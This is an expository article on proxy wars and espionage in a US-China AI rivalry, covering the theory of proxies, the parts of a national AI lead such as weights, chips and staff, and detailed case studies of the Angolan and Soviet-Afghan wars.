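# Proxy conflicts and espionage between states in an AI-driven rivalry

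## Proxies, espionage and what an AI lead consists of

In a proxy conflict, a state pursues its aims through somebody else's fighters and keeps its own forces out. States do this often. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan, 2010) counts 285 rebel groups active since 1945, of which 134 had an explicit or widely accepted link to a foreign government and another 30 had an alleged one. The United States and China, which now compete for a lead in artificial intelligence, both have nuclear weapons, so they have the same reason to avoid open war that the United States and the Soviet Union had during the Cold War. That leaves plenty of room for them to compete through proxies, espionage and sabotage.

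### Terms

A proxy is a state, armed group, company or person that acts in a conflict with the support of another state, which stays in the background. The Contras, the rebels whom the United States armed against Nicaragua's government in the 1980s, were proxies. A sponsor is the state that pays, arms or directs a proxy, as Iran does with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The Strategy Bridge's *The New Era of the Proliferated Proxy War* (2017) lists private military companies and hackers among likely future proxies.

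Espionage means secretly obtaining information that its holder wants to protect, as when an engineer photographs a chip design for a foreign intelligence service. Covert action means secretly influencing events abroad, as the CIA did in 1953 when it helped overthrow Iran's prime minister. Sabotage means deliberately damaging a rival's equipment, software or project. The best-known recent example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010.

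Deniability is a sponsor's ability to disown an act, whether or not others believe the denial. In March 2014 Vladimir Putin denied that the soldiers without insignia in Crimea were Russian; a month later he admitted that Russian troops had been there. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and for whom, and it can be slow. The NotPetya malware crippled companies around the world in June 2017, but the British and US governments did not publicly blame Russia's military until the following February.

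Scholars disagree about how much the word "proxy" should cover. Mumford (2013), in *Proxy Warfare*, includes any indirect engagement in a conflict by outsiders who want to influence its outcome, but excludes openly sending troops. Groh, in *Proxy War*, requires the sponsor to direct the local force, and describes a state that supplies weapons without trying to steer their use as only "donating assistance". A reviewer in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Understanding Proxy Warfare* objected that unconditional aid hardly exists, so the distinction makes little difference. The broader definition is more useful for the AI rivalry, where a government's link to a smuggler or a hacking firm is often in doubt.

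### Why nuclear rivals fight through others

Mumford explains the Cold War's many proxy wars with the stability/instability paradox. Nuclear weapons made direct war too dangerous for the superpowers, so they competed for influence in parts of Africa, Asia and Latin America where neither expected a clash to escalate.

Even states without nuclear weapons have reasons to support rebels instead of invading. According to Salehyan, a sponsor pays for equipment but loses few or no soldiers, and so faces less war-weariness at home. Local fighters know the terrain and may look more legitimate than an invading army. If they win, they govern the territory themselves. Foreign governments also tend to condemn support for rebels less strongly than an invasion, partly because outsiders cannot easily tell who started the rebellion or who directs it. This uncertainty can also keep the victim from retaliating,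 and it distorts the statistics. The standard data set on military disputes between states, as Salehyan used it, contained none between Iran and Israel, although Iran had armed Hezbollah and Hamas for years.

In *The Utility of Proxy War* (2019), Groh disputes that any of this makes proxy war a light burden for the sponsor. Groh counts the effort of keeping the proxy under control and the damage to the sponsor's reputation when that fails. Salehyan accepts that these risks exist, so the two disagree mostly about which of them to count as part of the burden.

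A sponsor may not want its proxy to win, so a proxy's defeat is weak evidence that its sponsor failed. Besides wars in which the sponsor seeks victory, Groh identifies "holding actions", which preserve the status quo; "meddling", which seeks a modest gain at low risk; and "feeding the chaos", in which prolonged violence keeps a rival from gaining power.

### What the sponsor cannot control

Groh compares a proxy to a tenant who gets a rent credit for shoveling snow. The tenant cares more about the credit than the snow, and will skip a day if the landlord is unlikely to notice. Salehyan describes the same problem using principal–agent theory, which social scientists use when one party hires another for a job it cannot fully observe. Before the deal, the sponsor cannot be sure which rebel leader is competent and shares its aims, so it may choose badly (adverse selection). After the deal, the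 proxy knows more than the sponsor about its own conduct, so it can hoard the money or fight a different war from the one the sponsor wanted (agency slack).

Both happened to Rwanda in the 1990s. Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of neighboring Zaire, was equipping Rwandan insurgents, so Rwanda armed Laurent Kabila, whose rebels overthrew Mobutu. Once in power, Kabila expelled his Rwandan advisers and armed the same insurgents. Cuba had sent Che Guevara to help Kabila three decades earlier, and Guevara had advised against backing him. Jordan had similar trouble with the Palestinian groups it hosted in the 1960s. They raided Israel without permission, which brought Israeli reprisals, and set up checkpoints and collected taxes inside Jordan. In September 1970 the Jordanian government turned its army on them.

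A proxy can also draw its sponsor deeper into a conflict. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the United States relied on the Northern Alliance, an Afghan coalition, to bring down the Taliban, and the quick victory drew it further into the country. Groh notes that al-Qaeda's leaders escaped through the Alliance's lines, and that the Alliance's commanders then used American resources to resist the central government Washington was trying to build.

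Sponsors have remedies, but each has a drawback. They can screen candidates through training, which takes a long time. They can place advisers in the proxy's units, but a captured adviser reveals the sponsor's involvement. They can also threaten to cut off supplies, but this works only while the proxy still needs them, so some sponsors, Salehyan argues, give a group enough to survive but not enough to win. The threat is weaker still if the proxy has a second sponsor. FPRI's *Dueling Dyads* (2021) adds that a proxy may widen its aims as it grows stronger, and then reject a settlement that everybody else accepts. That weakens the sponsor's position in negotiations, because a state that cannot stop its proxy has little to offer in return for concessions.

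All of these remedies involve a trade-off between control and deniability. Supervising a proxy closely gives the sponsor more control but leaves evidence of its involvement. Heinkelmann-Wild and Mehrl (2021), in *Indirect Governance at War*, treat this as a choice between two kinds of support, "hands-on" delegation and "hands-off" orchestration. The theory comes from the study of rebellions, but a state that hires hackers or arsonists faces the same choice, and it usually knows less about the people it is paying than a sponsor of rebels does.

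### The parts of an AI lead

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that a developer sets by training the model on data. They hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a strong model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The company's model gains part of the stronger model's ability without the company having access to the stronger model's weights.

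An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. It can search a network, write code, run it and correct its mistakes with little human help. (It has nothing to do with the "agent" of principal–agent theory.)

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models a national lead in AI as a system that needs specialized chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers. A state can build up each of these inputs, and an adversary can try to degrade it. The inputs grow at different speeds, so a country with plenty of chips may stall because it lacks the electricity to run them. The opportunities for a spy or saboteur also differ greatly between inputs.

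| Part of the lead | Can a rival copy it? | Buy it? | Get it through an insider? | Destroy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Slowly; a stolen design still needs a factory | Yes, unless export controls forbid the sale | Dealers can divert shipments | Yes; data centers are large and cannot move |
| Weights | Yes, completely | Usually only the use of the model | Yes, from someone with access | Hardly; developers keep backups |
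| Training methods | Yes | Partly, by hiring people who know them | Yes | No |
| Data | Yes | Often, by license | Yes | Hardly, though a rival can corrupt them |
| Staff | No; expertise takes years | Yes, with better pay | Yes, by bribery or recruitment | By arrest, travel bans or killing |
| Use by the state | In outline | The software, but not the experience | Only knowledge of it | For a time, by disrupting networks |

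Theft and sabotage target different parts of an AI lead. Thieves target what is easy to copy but hard to destroy, such as model weights, while saboteurs target data centers, which are hard to copy but easier to destroy. Copying weights leaves the owner's file in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. RAND, a US research organization, grades developers' protection against such theft on a five-step scale. Buyers whom US companies exclude can reach the models through "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that hide who the user is. Because data centers are exposed, some strategists propose deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI project.

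A state's experience in using AI is the hardest part of its lead to steal. An army or intelligence service that has learned where a model fails, and has rebuilt its routines around the model, has know-how that a rival can't get by copying files.

### Where the United States and China stand

At the end of 2026 American companies still build the strongest models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, in data that end in December 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In the spring of 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

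Other figures put the US lead over China at only a few percent, but a gap that size can amount to several months of progress. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best US model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models, for example, have trailed the best closed ones by eight points on its index since January 2026. Eight points is only about 5 percent of GPT-5's score of 150, but it corresponds to four months of progress.

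The gap also depends on the task. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public text ranking at a much lower price, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, which matter most for espionage (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could slip as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

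Apart from the models themselves, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts the United States clearly ahead in chips and capital, and China ahead in energy. According to the bank, American companies and officials concentrate on the most capable systems, while Beijing wants to spread good, cheap ones through the whole economy.

The two industries also differ in how many targets they offer an attacker. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three companies at the American frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and dozens of capable developers in China. One of the Chinese developers, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. A spy looking for the best American weights has only a few companies to target, while a saboteur who wanted to stop Chinese AI would have a great many.

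### The dispute over the race

Some writers doubt that "race" is the right word. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to companies that profit from it. By its account, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while winning Pentagon contracts, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case. In 2025 a political fund backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

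Chinese policy documents fit poorly with the idea that the state is racing to build AGI. Beijing's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI, and the current Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state-led attempt would require.

The evidence on lobbying is good, but it shows who gains from talk of a race, not whether the rivalry exists. Transformer also discloses an interest of its own, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the research centers that shaped US export controls. And China did announce in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, holds that the competition is already under way and that the United States should extend its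 lead as far as it can. The two positions are partly compatible. Two states can compete hard over AI without both racing to build AGI, and a government that believes in a race will spy and restrict exports even if there isn't one.

Drexel (2026) argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that neither side is likely to gain a lasting, dominant lead, because Chinese developers follow American ones within months and at a fraction of the cost. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The argument would fail if AI systems began to improve themselves so quickly that a few months' head start became decisive, which Drexel thinks improbable. If Drexel is right, stolen weights lose much of their value within a year, and espionage or sabotage mainly gains a state time.

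### Four questions

The same questions apply to every case that follows, from Angola to the Gulf. Who acted for whom, and how firm is the evidence of the link? What was gained, and did it go to the sponsor or the proxy? How did those involved hide the operation, and for how long? What limited the operation: the proxy's own aims, exposure, the target's defenses, or the fear of a larger war?

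## The war in Angola, 1975 to 1991

In April 1974 radical army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship, and the country began to give up its African colonies. Angola had three armed independence movements, all hostile to one another. In January 1975 they signed an agreement with Portugal to share power and hold elections before independence on November 11, but it collapsed within months. By November Cuban, South African and Zairian soldiers were fighting in Angola, the Soviet Union was arming one movement, and the CIA was arming the other two. Few of these outside powers could steer the group they supported, and Cuba drew the Soviet Union further into the war than Soviet leaders had intended.

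### Three movements and their backers

| Movement | Leader | Main support | Backers in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPLA (People's Movement for the Liberation of Angola) | Agostinho Neto | The Mbundu, and the capital, Luanda | Soviet Union, Cuba |
| FNLA (National Front for the Liberation of Angola) | Holden Roberto | The Bakongo, in the north | Zaire, United States, South Africa; China until late 1975 |
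| UNITA (National Union for the Total Independence of Angola) | Jonas Savimbi | The Ovimbundu, in the center | South Africa, United States |

Ideology explains these pairings only in part. The MPLA had Marxist leaders, but Moscow thought Neto a poor commander and had suspended its aid before the coup in Lisbon. Savimbi had taken an interest in Maoism before he took South African money. William Blum, a critic of US policy, quotes a 1975 exchange in which a congressional committee asked CIA director William Colby how the three movements differed. Colby answered that they were all for "some fuzzy kind of social system". When asked why China backed the MPLA's rivals, he said, "Because the Soviets are backing the MPLA is the simplest answer."

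### IAFEATURE

The CIA had paid Roberto since 1962, according to the Center for National Security Studies' *CIA's Secret War in Angola*. In January 1975 the White House approved another $300,000 for him. On July 18 President Gerald Ford authorized a far larger covert program, codenamed IAFEATURE, with an initial budget of $14 million. Ford added about $11 million in August and $7 million in November. George H. W. Bush, who had succeeded Colby, told Congress that the total was $31.7 million in *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence* (1976).

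Much of what outsiders know about the program comes from John Stockwell, who ran the CIA's Angola task force. He resigned in 1977 and published a hostile memoir, *In Search of Enemies*. The program was at first meant only to slow the MPLA down. According to the summary of the book in Time's *Our War in Angola*, CIA officers soon saw the conflict as "our war" and wanted to win it. US Air Force planes carried weapons to Kinshasa, the capital of Zaire, and Zairian and South African aircraft took them on to Angola.

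The CIA gave Israel 50 Redeye missiles in exchange for 50 captured Soviet ones, so that the guerrillas could shoot down the MPLA's Soviet-built jets without leaving American missiles on the battlefield. The guerrillas handled their new equipment so carelessly that the agency sent in paramilitary experts, whom it officially described as intelligence gatherers. Hersh's *C.I.A. lies misled Congress about war* (1978) reported Stockwell's allegation that the agency had at first hidden its use of American advisers from the White House and Congress. Colby admitted the arms shipments but denied that Americans had joined the fighting. He told Time that "our people" sometimes went in to check on what was happening.

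The CIA had chosen its proxy badly, a case of adverse selection. It had paid Roberto about $10,000 a year as one of its main informants on Angola, and its briefings repeated his descriptions of his rivals, Neto as a "drunken, psychotic poet" and Savimbi as a thief. Roberto did not report his own dealings with China and North Korea, according to The New York Review of Books. Stockwell wrote that his team found a hundredth of the troops Roberto had claimed for the FNLA, in an account reprinted in the Coalition to Oppose the Arms Trade's *1975, Angola*. The CIA then brought in UNITA as well.

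Mobutu, Zaire's ruler and Roberto's relative by marriage, was also an unreliable middleman. According to Stockwell's account in Time, he pocketed the program's last $1,376,700, which was meant for Roberto and Savimbi.

Stockwell had broken with the CIA and had reasons to make it look bad, but Robert Hultslander, a colleague who stayed loyal for longer, gave much the same account. Hultslander reached Luanda as station chief in August 1975, convinced that the MPLA had to be stopped. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Robert W. Hultslander, Last CIA Station Chief in Luanda, Angola* (1998), he recalled concluding within three months that the MPLA was the movement best qualified to govern. His senior FNLA contact tried to move stolen goods through the CIA's secure facilities. Hultslander blamed the covert program for the poor analysis in Washington, because an agency that is arming a group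 has a motive to think well of it. He gave the interview more than two decades later, knowing how the war had gone.

### South Africa invades and Cuba sends troops

South Africa ruled neighboring Namibia and feared that an MPLA government would give bases to SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement. In July 1975 it approved 20 million rand in arms and equipment for the FNLA and UNITA, and soon sent instructors. The MPLA kept gaining ground, and on October 14 a South African column crossed into Angola and drove north at 60 to 70 kilometers a day.

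South Africa denied that its soldiers were in Angola, and Western newspapers credited the victories to the FNLA and UNITA. The MPLA denounced the invasion on October 22, but the truth took weeks to become widely known. The deception mattered because Black African governments that disliked the MPLA disliked apartheid South Africa far more. On December 3 Deng Xiaoping, then China's vice premier, told Ford that the South African presence was "the primary problem" in continuing to help, according to a transcript in the National Security Archive's *Secret Cuban Documents on History of Africa Involvement* (2002). Ford replied that the United States had nothing to do with it. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Congress the same, but one of his aides later conceded that the administration "certainly did not discourage" the invasion. There is also evidence that the CIA helped ferry South African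 arms to the front.

The best-known account of Cuba's part comes from the historian Piero Gleijeses, who persuaded officials in Havana to copy more than 3,000 pages of closed files for him. In August 1975 Neto asked Cuba for military instructors, expecting no more than a hundred. Havana offered 480 because it thought a smaller group could not defend itself. In *Havana’s Policy in Africa, 1959-76*, Gleijeses found that about 40 of them first fought on October 23, north of Luanda. The South African column had already crossed the border by then, although the Ford administration claimed that Cuba had intervened first. The Independent reported in 2002 that CIA reports from the time of the American decision did not mention the Cubans, whereas the version the Senate heard in December 1975 gave them a leading part.

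On November 4, with the South Africans closing in on the port of Benguela, Cuba decided to send combat troops. The first 158, from an elite unit, reached Luanda within days. On November 10 Roberto attacked the capital head-on. His South African advisers had warned him against it because the only road ran between marshes, in full view of the enemy's guns. MPLA and Cuban artillery routed his column. The Cubans then held a line less than 200 miles south of Luanda, and by late December they roughly matched the South Africans in numbers. The Cuban force eventually reached 36,000, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Fidel's African Adventures*.

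### Congress cuts off the money

On December 19, 1975, the Senate voted 54 to 22 to stop military aid to the anti-Soviet factions. Saigon had fallen eight months earlier, and the Robert MacNeil Report's *Angola* said that many members of Congress feared another Vietnam. This first ban, the Tunney Amendment, was part of a defense spending bill that Ford signed in February. The CIA canceled arms shipments that were still on their way and stopped recruiting foreign fighters. Bush told Congress that the agency spent a last $3.85 million on items such as food, clothing and shelter for the movements' followers. In mid-1976 the Clark Amendment, named after Senator Dick Clark of Iowa, turned the cutoff into a lasting ban.

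Because of the vote, the CIA's proxies also lost their strongest ally, South Africa, which would not fight on alone and withdrew its troops from Angola by the end of March 1976. By then most African governments had recognized the MPLA. The ban changed how US officials approached covert action for years. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2016), declassified records show intelligence officials accepting that they should consult Congress before any paramilitary program, and the Carter administration settled for covert propaganda against the Cuban presence.

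According to the History News Network's *Kissinger Considered Attack on Cuba Following Angola Incursion*, Kissinger ordered plans in March 1976 for air strikes on Cuba and the mining of its harbors, and told Ford that "we are going to have to smash Castro", though probably not before that year's election, which Ford lost. An attack on Cuba might have turned a war between proxies into a confrontation with the Soviet Union.

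### Did Cuba act for Moscow?

In 1975 most Western governments saw Cuba as a Soviet proxy. Ford and Kissinger spoke of "the Soviet Union and their Cuban mercenaries". People who knew Cuba well had doubts even then (*Cuba’s Role in Angola Changed the Course of African History*, Jacobin, 2025), and the documents have largely confirmed those doubts.

The timing is the strongest evidence that Cuba sent troops on its own initiative. Cuba decided on November 4 to send regular troops, and Castro told the Soviet ambassador the next day. Senior Soviet officials learned of it by chance, when one of their embassies in Africa passed on a request for landing rights. They drafted a letter to dissuade Castro, but the first soldiers had already left. Gleijeses found that for the first two months, Cuban troops crossed the Atlantic only in Cuba's own ships and aging aircraft. Cuba asked the Soviet Union for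 long-range planes after Barbados, under American pressure, stopped letting the flights refuel. The Soviet ambassador then offered only ten charter flights, according to a Cuban memorandum published by the National Security Archive.

The historian Odd Arne Westad, who worked in Soviet Communist Party files, agrees on the main point. His *Moscow and the Angolan Crisis, 1974-1976* describes Castro acting "without Moscow's agreement or knowledge" after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, flatly refused in August to transport Cuban troops. But Westad writes that Cuban combat units arrived as early as September, some of them on Soviet aircraft, and that the Soviet General Staff took over the airlift after November 11. Soviet records that became available later support Gleijeses's account that the only Cubans there before November were instructors. The truth about the airlift may lie between the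 two accounts, since an American consul in the Azores reported Soviet-made long-range airliners carrying Cubans from December 20.

Gleijeses' sources have a serious weakness. Cuban officials chose which documents to release and censored about 80 pages, and he could not copy the cables in which Castro directed the campaign. Other historians cannot check the files because Cuba's archives remain closed, as the Polish survey *Kubańczycy w Angoli na tle kubańskiej obecności w Afryce* (2025) notes. Gleijeses concedes that no available document directly settles whether Cuba was a proxy. Still, Soviet officials' recollections match the Cuban account, and they had no reason to invent a story in which a small ally ignored them.

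Moscow was not directing Cuba in November 1975, so Cuba was not a Soviet proxy by Groh's definition, but it was never independent of Moscow. A 1965 agreement required Cuba to ask permission before passing on Soviet weapons, so its instructors brought 12,000 Czech rifles for the Angolans. On January 16, 1976, the Soviet Union agreed to ship 35 million rubles' worth of arms directly to the Cuban troops in Angola. Cuba could not have fought a long war without such supplies. Castro had sent his troops before securing this support, betting correctly that Moscow would not let them lose.

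The Soviet Union and its ally Cuba later disagreed about who should run Angola. Soviet party experts favored Nito Alves, a pro-Soviet MPLA leader, while Castro continued to support Neto. When Alves's supporters attempted a coup in May 1977, Cuban soldiers helped Neto put it down. Neto's government then killed thousands of suspected opponents.

### The oil that both sides needed

Most of Angola's oil came from Cabinda, a small province separated from the rest of the country by a strip of Zaire. The American company Gulf Oil pumped it, and from 1975 the MPLA controlled the province and collected the taxes and royalties. Gulf stopped production that December under pressure from the State Department but resumed within months. Oil became the MPLA government's main source of foreign currency, and so paid for much of its war.

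Cuban troops guarded an American company's oil installations against Cabindan separatists. There were more than 2,000 of these troops, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of a Wikipedia article and a weak source for the number. The company's payments helped a government that Washington refused to recognize and later armed rebels against. Yet the arrangement suited nearly everyone, because the MPLA needed the revenue, Cuba needed the MPLA to survive, and the United States did not want an American company's oil field to burn.

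South Africa had no such stake. In May 1985 Angolan soldiers intercepted a team of South African commandos in Cabinda, killed two and captured their captain, who said they had come to blow up the oil complex. The site still needed guards against anyone who did not share an interest in protecting it.

### UNITA's second war and the 1988 accords

The FNLA never recovered from its defeat in 1976. Savimbi retreated to the southeast with about 2,000 guerrillas. According to South African History Online, before returning to Savimbi, South Africa's generals first tried to build a surrogate force around Daniel Chipenda, a defector from the MPLA, but gave up because they found him unreliable. By 1977 they had a full-time liaison officer with UNITA.

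*Angola and the U.S.* (1984), a policy paper that urged Washington to support UNITA, claimed that the group controlled a third of Angola by 1984. Congress repealed the Clark Amendment in 1985. From 1986 the CIA again sent weapons to Savimbi, including Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, which it was also supplying to the Afghan rebels. UNITA now had two sponsors, so each had less control over it.

In 1987 the MPLA's army, with Soviet advisers, marched on UNITA's stronghold at Mavinga, and South African forces drove it back. Castro sent 15,000 reinforcements under General Arnaldo Ochoa, who reportedly complained that he had been sent to a lost war to take the blame, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Beginning of the End*. Early in 1988 South African and UNITA forces repeatedly attacked the town of Cuito Cuanavale but failed to take it. The University of Ottawa's *Case Study* calls this an MPLA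 victory, and Nelson Mandela credited the Cubans' success with hastening the end of apartheid. Other accounts call the battle inconclusive, since South Africa had already saved UNITA. The Cuban columns that moved towards the Namibian border that spring probably worried the South African government more than the battle did.

Chatham House's *Fidel Castro's Greatest Legacy in Africa Is in Angola* (2016) attributes the MPLA's willingness to negotiate to the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s and to Cuba's wish to reduce its commitment. In December 1988 Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed the New York Accords, with the United States as mediator. South Africa, whose troops had already left Angola, agreed to Namibia's independence, and Cuba agreed to withdraw about 50,000 soldiers in stages under UN supervision. The last Cuban soldiers left in May 1991.

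### The war after the sponsors

UNITA was not a party to the accords, and American aid to it continued until 1991, when Savimbi and the MPLA signed a separate peace. Angola held its first multiparty elections in September 1992. Savimbi lost the first round of the presidential vote, alleged fraud and went back to war. His Cold War sponsors had stopped supporting him, but UNITA could buy its own weapons with money from the diamond mines it held. The United States had begun funding the MPLA's opponents in 1975 to keep it from power, and recognized its government in 1993.

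Chatham House puts Cuban deaths in African conflicts at 4,300 or more. Far more Angolans died. The Texas Observer (1978) gave an unsourced figure of 70,000 when most of the war was still to come, and common estimates for the whole conflict start at half a million. About four million people, roughly a third of the population, had to leave their homes. Government troops killed Savimbi on February 22, 2002, and his surviving commanders signed a ceasefire six weeks later.

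## The war in Afghanistan, 1979 to 1992

The Soviet Union had kept its own combat troops out of Angola, but it sent an army into Afghanistan. The United States armed the rebels fighting that army, in what became the largest covert operation in US history up to that time. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015) reports that the war killed at least a million civilians, about 90,000 rebel fighters and 14,500 Soviet soldiers.

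Afghan communists took power in a coup in April 1978 and soon faced a revolt in the countryside. The rebels called themselves mujahideen, fighters in a holy war. In the spring of 1979, US officials discussed helping them but thought sending weapons was too risky, according to the State Department's *Structure and Scope of the Foreign Relations Series*. In July, President Jimmy Carter approved nonlethal aid. Soviet troops invaded in the last week of December, killed the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, and replaced him with another communist. Within days, Carter authorized weapons for the rebels.

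The July package of American aid, which came before the invasion, was worth only $695,000, as the State Department's intelligence chief, Ronald Spiers, recorded in *Briefing Memorandum From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research* in 1980. It paid for propaganda and for items such as food, medicine and radios. A few writers have cited the early aid to argue that Washington lured Moscow into the war, but Soviet leaders had a stronger reason to invade. The revolt was close to toppling a communist government, and they no longer trusted the man who ran it.

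### The supply line through Pakistan

The CIA first drew Soviet-made rifles, machine guns, mines and rocket launchers from its own reserve stocks, and then bought more on the international arms market. According to Spiers, US Air Force transports flew the weapons to Saudi Arabia, and Saudi aircraft took them to Pakistan. Pakistani instructors trained the Afghans, and Americans taught those instructors in Saudi Arabia when they needed special skills. No Americans handled supplies or trained Afghans inside Pakistan. The CIA's station chief in Islamabad settled the details with Pakistan's president, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, and with Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the country's main intelligence service.

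Pakistan also gave the rebels weapons of its own. The State Department's *Intelligence Information Cable Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* records a briefing for Zia in May 1980 on recent deliveries, including 300,000 rounds of rifle ammunition.

Pakistan's ISI dealt with the mujahideen day to day, while the CIA provided money, some weapons and general supervision, according to Global Issues' *Anatomy of a Victory*. ISI therefore decided which groups got the weapons. Groh's definition requires a sponsor to direct the local force, and by that definition the mujahideen were more Pakistan's proxies than America's.

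Washington had little choice but to work through Pakistan, because it had no other good route into Afghanistan. The presidential directive *U.S. Policy, Programs and Strategy in Afghanistan* (1985) ordered officials to track supplies in transit and confirm that rebel groups were using them in combat, but also to stay on good terms with Pakistan. Questioning ISI too closely about missing weapons would have put the supply line at risk.

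### The budget

The most reliable figures date from Carter's last months in office. His officials authorized $60 million for fiscal year 1981 and expected Saudi Arabia to pay half. In late 1980 CIA director Stansfield Turner asked for $80 million because ISI's chief had said that Pakistan could now distribute all the weapons it received. But the editors' notes to Turner's request, *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner*, cite White House papers from the same month that give the new total as $70 million.

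The official record stops there, leaving only outside estimates for the Reagan years. In May 2026 the State Department's *Ronald Reagan Administration (1981–1989)*, a list of document collections, still showed both volumes on Afghanistan as awaiting clearance. MERIP's *The CIA in Afghanistan* (1986) collected some of the outside estimates and warned that even ballpark figures were hard to find. Its range for the early 1980s fits the American half of the official budget. The later numbers, including those in Guinness World Records' *Most expensive covert action*, cannot be checked against official figures.

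| Period | Amount | Saudi money included? | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1979 | $695,000 | No | Declassified memorandum |
| 1980 to 1982 | $20–30 million a year | No | Estimates in MERIP; close to the official figure for 1981 |
| Fiscal year 1981 | $60 million, then $70–80 million | Yes, half | Declassified memorandums; final total unclear |
| 1983 | About $50 million | No | Estimate in MERIP |
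| 1984 | $200 million | Unclear | Guinness World Records; no official record |
| 1987, the peak | $630 million | Unclear | Often repeated; no official record |

American aims grew as funding increased. Carter's order referred only to "harassment" of the Soviet forces. By early 1983, according to MERIP, the "bleeders" in Reagan's administration had prevailed. They wanted a longer war to drain the Soviet Union rather than a negotiated withdrawal, a strategy close to what Groh calls feeding the chaos. The 1985 directive made Soviet withdrawal the ultimate goal, but it also listed interim aims, such as isolating Moscow in the Islamic world, that would serve the United States however the war ended.

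### From Soviet-made weapons to the Stinger

At first the CIA avoided supplying American weapons, as it had in Angola, so that nobody could trace captured ones to the United States. According to Small Wars Journal's *Did Reagan Defeat the Soviets in Afghanistan?*, the rebels' foreign arms were British, Chinese or from the Eastern Bloc. Soviet-made guns were also practical because the rebels could load them with captured ammunition.

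Zia had even more reason than Washington to be cautious, because Pakistan was within easy reach of Soviet forces. In early 1980 American newspapers reported on the program, citing White House officials, and Zia threatened to end Pakistan's part in it if there were more leaks. He also hesitated to pass on the SA-7, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, although it was a Soviet design. Such missiles were scarce. Egypt donated 15 launchers, and the CIA bought others through intermediaries from a source in Bulgaria, a Soviet ally. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee (Intelligence) Meeting*, officials planned in 1980 to have friendly Arab governments and Pakistan seek more from countries such as Algeria.

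The rebels needed the missiles to counter the Mi-24, an armored helicopter gunship that was the most effective Soviet weapon of the war. None of the early substitutes worked well. Kunkle (2023), in *The Cobra and the Mongoose*, gives the SA-7 a 3 percent chance of bringing down an aircraft. The Swiss Oerlikon cannon was too heavy to carry through the mountains. A British Blowpipe gunner had to stay in the open while steering the missile to its target. A Pakistani intelligence source knew of no confirmed Blowpipe kill after a year of use.

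The American Stinger weighed about 35 pounds, guided itself to its target once fired, could hit an aircraft from any side and was not diverted by the flares that Soviet helicopters dropped as decoys. The CIA opposed sending it because it feared Moscow would retaliate against Pakistan, Slate reported in 2001. The CIA and the Pentagon worried that the missiles would end up in other hands, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Some officials also wanted to protect the design, but by 1985 the Soviet Union had obtained it through a leak from a NATO country.

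Zia at first opposed supplying the Stinger missile because he thought it was too easy to trace, but in late 1985 he asked visiting members of Congress for it, according to the blog Wiser Today (2009). The Soviet offensive was then at its height. Reagan signed the order to supply it in April 1986. On September 25 the rebels fired five Stingers and destroyed three Mi-24 helicopters. The CIA sent about 300 of the missiles that year and 700 the next.

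The United States had little deniability left by then. The New Republic had reported early in Reagan's presidency that the United States, China, Pakistan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia were helping to arm the rebels. The Stinger added physical proof, a missile with American markings that a Soviet officer could show to journalists.

### Did the Stinger drive the Soviet army out?

Many Americans came to believe that the Stinger missile had changed the course of the war. Charlie Wilson, the Texas congressman who had championed the rebels, said it had put the Russians "on foot", and Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA officer involved in the operation, called it a strategic turning point. A US Army study credited the rebels with shooting down 269 aircraft with 340 missiles, a success rate of 79 percent. Schroeder (2007) repeated the figure of 269 in Arms Control Today, and Guinness World Records' *Most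 accurate human-portable anti-aircraft missile* lists the 79 percent success rate as a record.

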